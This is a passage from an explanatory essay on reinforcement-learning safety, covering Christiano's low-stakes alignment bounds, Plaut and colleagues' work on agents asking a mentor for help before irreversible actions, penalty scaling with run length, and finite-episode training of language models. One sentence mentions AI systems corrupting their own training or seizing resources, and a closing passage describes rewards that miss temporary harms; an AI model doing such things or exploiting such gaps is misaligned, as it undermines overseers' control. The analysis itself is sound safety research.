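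If one broken vase hardly matters, the designer can rely on the average. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), makes this idea precise in *low stakes alignment*. He calls stakes low when a handful of decisions can hardly affect the outcome, and the average matters instead, taken over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

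Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this number, and let k be the delay, in steps, before new data can affect the system's decisions. Christiano's goal is for total utility after T decisions to fall short of an always well-behaved system's by at most a constant times

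$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Christiano adds up the losses from individual decisions. Each loss is at most ρ, and a system that keeps training on the situations it meets can correct its mistakes. With a perfect objective and a convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum to get stuck in), standard training keeps the sum on the order of √T. Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, and he argues only that something similar is likely for them.

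Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 per step for a million steps, and k is 100. If no decision can reduce the reward by more than 0.01, the bound is 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. If a decision can reduce it by 100, as breaking a vase does, the bound is 10 million, or ten times the total. In that case, the bound falls below the total only after 100 million steps, and reaches 1% of it after a trillion. The two cases are equivalent under limit-average reward because it depends only on the average as the number of steps goes to infinity.

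A permanent trap fails the condition more severely. Falling into Pit loses the reward of every remaining step, so ρ grows with the length of the run and the bound never becomes small compared with the total. A recoverable harm fails the condition when the designer considers even one occurrence too many. Retraining then starts too late to prevent the harm, and a guarantee that allows on the order of √T mistakes doesn't rule out a single harmful one.

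Christiano describes a low-stakes world, with so many safeguards that no single decision can change much, where AI could still make things worse through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. The low-stakes condition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. Christiano sees low-stakes alignment and the handling of catastrophes as roughly the two halves of the whole problem.

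### Asking for help before acting

An agent that cannot afford to learn from its own mistakes needs another source of information. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it a mentor. The agent meets T situations x_1, x_2, ..., x_T, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of action y_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes these chances. It tries to maximise their product,

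$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. For Plaut and colleagues a catastrophe is any irreparable harm, but the mathematics works equally well if the designer counts a broken vase as one. The product is then the chance that the agent breaks no vases at all.

A single failure can affect the product much more than the average. If 999 payoffs are 1 and one is 0, the average is 0.999 and the product is 0. If all 1,000 payoffs are 0.999, the average is still 0.999, but the product is about 0.37.

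Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret, not just the regret per step, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. To learn from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it elsewhere. They therefore assume that the payoff from copying the mentor's action from a similar situation differs from the payoff of the mentor's action in the present situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

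This assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has regret approaching 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the correct action in another. Take a million rounds, 10,000 sections, two actions and L = 1. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

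The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before it follows the policy it has picked, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the risk from each mistake small. The bounds on expected regret and on the expected number of questions are

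$$O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right)\quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\Big)\right).$$

Here n is the number of features describing a situation, d measures how rich the class of policies is, D is the largest distance between two situations, and σ is smaller when situations can cluster more tightly. The same regret bound holds for the sum of payoffs, so its total shortfall also vanishes.

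The dependence on n is severe. The powers of T alone, without the other factors, give the following values for a million rounds.

| Features | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, bringing the first number down to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case bounds, but they give little assurance for a robot that describes its surroundings with hundreds of features.

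*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions the agent asks its mentor. With one feature and T equal to a million rounds, the power of T in the bound on questions falls from 100,000 to about 32,000, while the power in the regret bound rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The paper also extends the method to multichain processes without resets and proves that the agent's reward per step approaches the mentor's. The mentor supplies information that an agent facing an irreversible choice would otherwise lack. However, the reward guarantee again covers only the average, so recoverable losses can add up. A designer who wants no broken vases still has to count breaking one as a catastrophe, and even then the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

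### Runs of known length

Breaking one vase and breaking none give the same average reward only if the run never ends. In a run of N steps, a penalty of c lowers the average by c/N, so an agent that compares exact averages leaves the vase alone. But with c = 100 and a million steps, the difference is only 0.0001 per step, and a learning algorithm whose estimates are off by 0.001 per step could easily miss it.

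The length of the run also matters when breaking a vase brings a lasting benefit. Suppose breaking it opens a shortcut that adds 0.001 to the reward at each step. This offsets a penalty of 100 after 100,000 steps, so an agent that maximises its average reward breaks the vase only if the run is longer than that. A designer who knows the run length N can set the penalty to c = κN, where κ is the reward per step worth giving up to save one vase. With κ = 0.01 and a million steps, c is 10,000 and the shortcut adds only 1,000, so the agent leaves the vase intact. If the run then lasts twenty million steps, the shortcut adds 20,000 and the agent breaks the vase. Scaling the penalty therefore works only if the designer has a reliable upper limit on the length of the run.

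### How developers train language models

Reinforcement learning for language models uses short runs. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token. The run ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward typically comes only at the end, and developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 because the run is finite.

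Limit-average reward would be useless for this kind of training. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same process as unending, with the end marker leading to a permanent state where the reward is 0, and its objective is the undiscounted total reward. The limit-average reward would be 0 for every model that finishes its answers, whether the answers were good or bad.

Agents that use software tools also train in finite runs. In *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent completes tasks across several applications, and an attempt ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. Ma and colleagues use a discount factor of 1. They found that discounting shortened attempts and caused the agent to fail more of the hard tasks. With the largest model, their method completed 79% of the standard test tasks, while a rival method with a default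 discount factor of 0.95 completed 57%. They attribute the rival method's poor results to its discounting, which reduces the value of a success forty turns later to 13%.

The limit result therefore does not apply to the way language models are usually trained. If the reward includes a penalty of c for a harmful act, the act lowers that attempt's score by the full c, whenever it happens. The result would apply if developers trained a model in a single unending run and scored it by its limit-average reward.

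A penalty can also fail because the act is too rare in training. Training averages over many attempts, so a penalty of c for an act that happens in one attempt in a million lowers the average score by only c/1,000,000. In 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the act never happens, in which case even an enormous penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

A reward based on the final result can also miss a temporary harm. In *ProCredit*, an attempt's total score depends on which checks the task passes at the end. An agent that sets an alarm correctly, changes it to the wrong time and then corrects it gets the same total as one that sets it correctly once. The method gives the mistaken turn less credit, but if the alarm fails to ring before the correction, the total does not include that harm. This problem comes from the reward function, and the designer can fix it by adding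 a penalty for the act itself.
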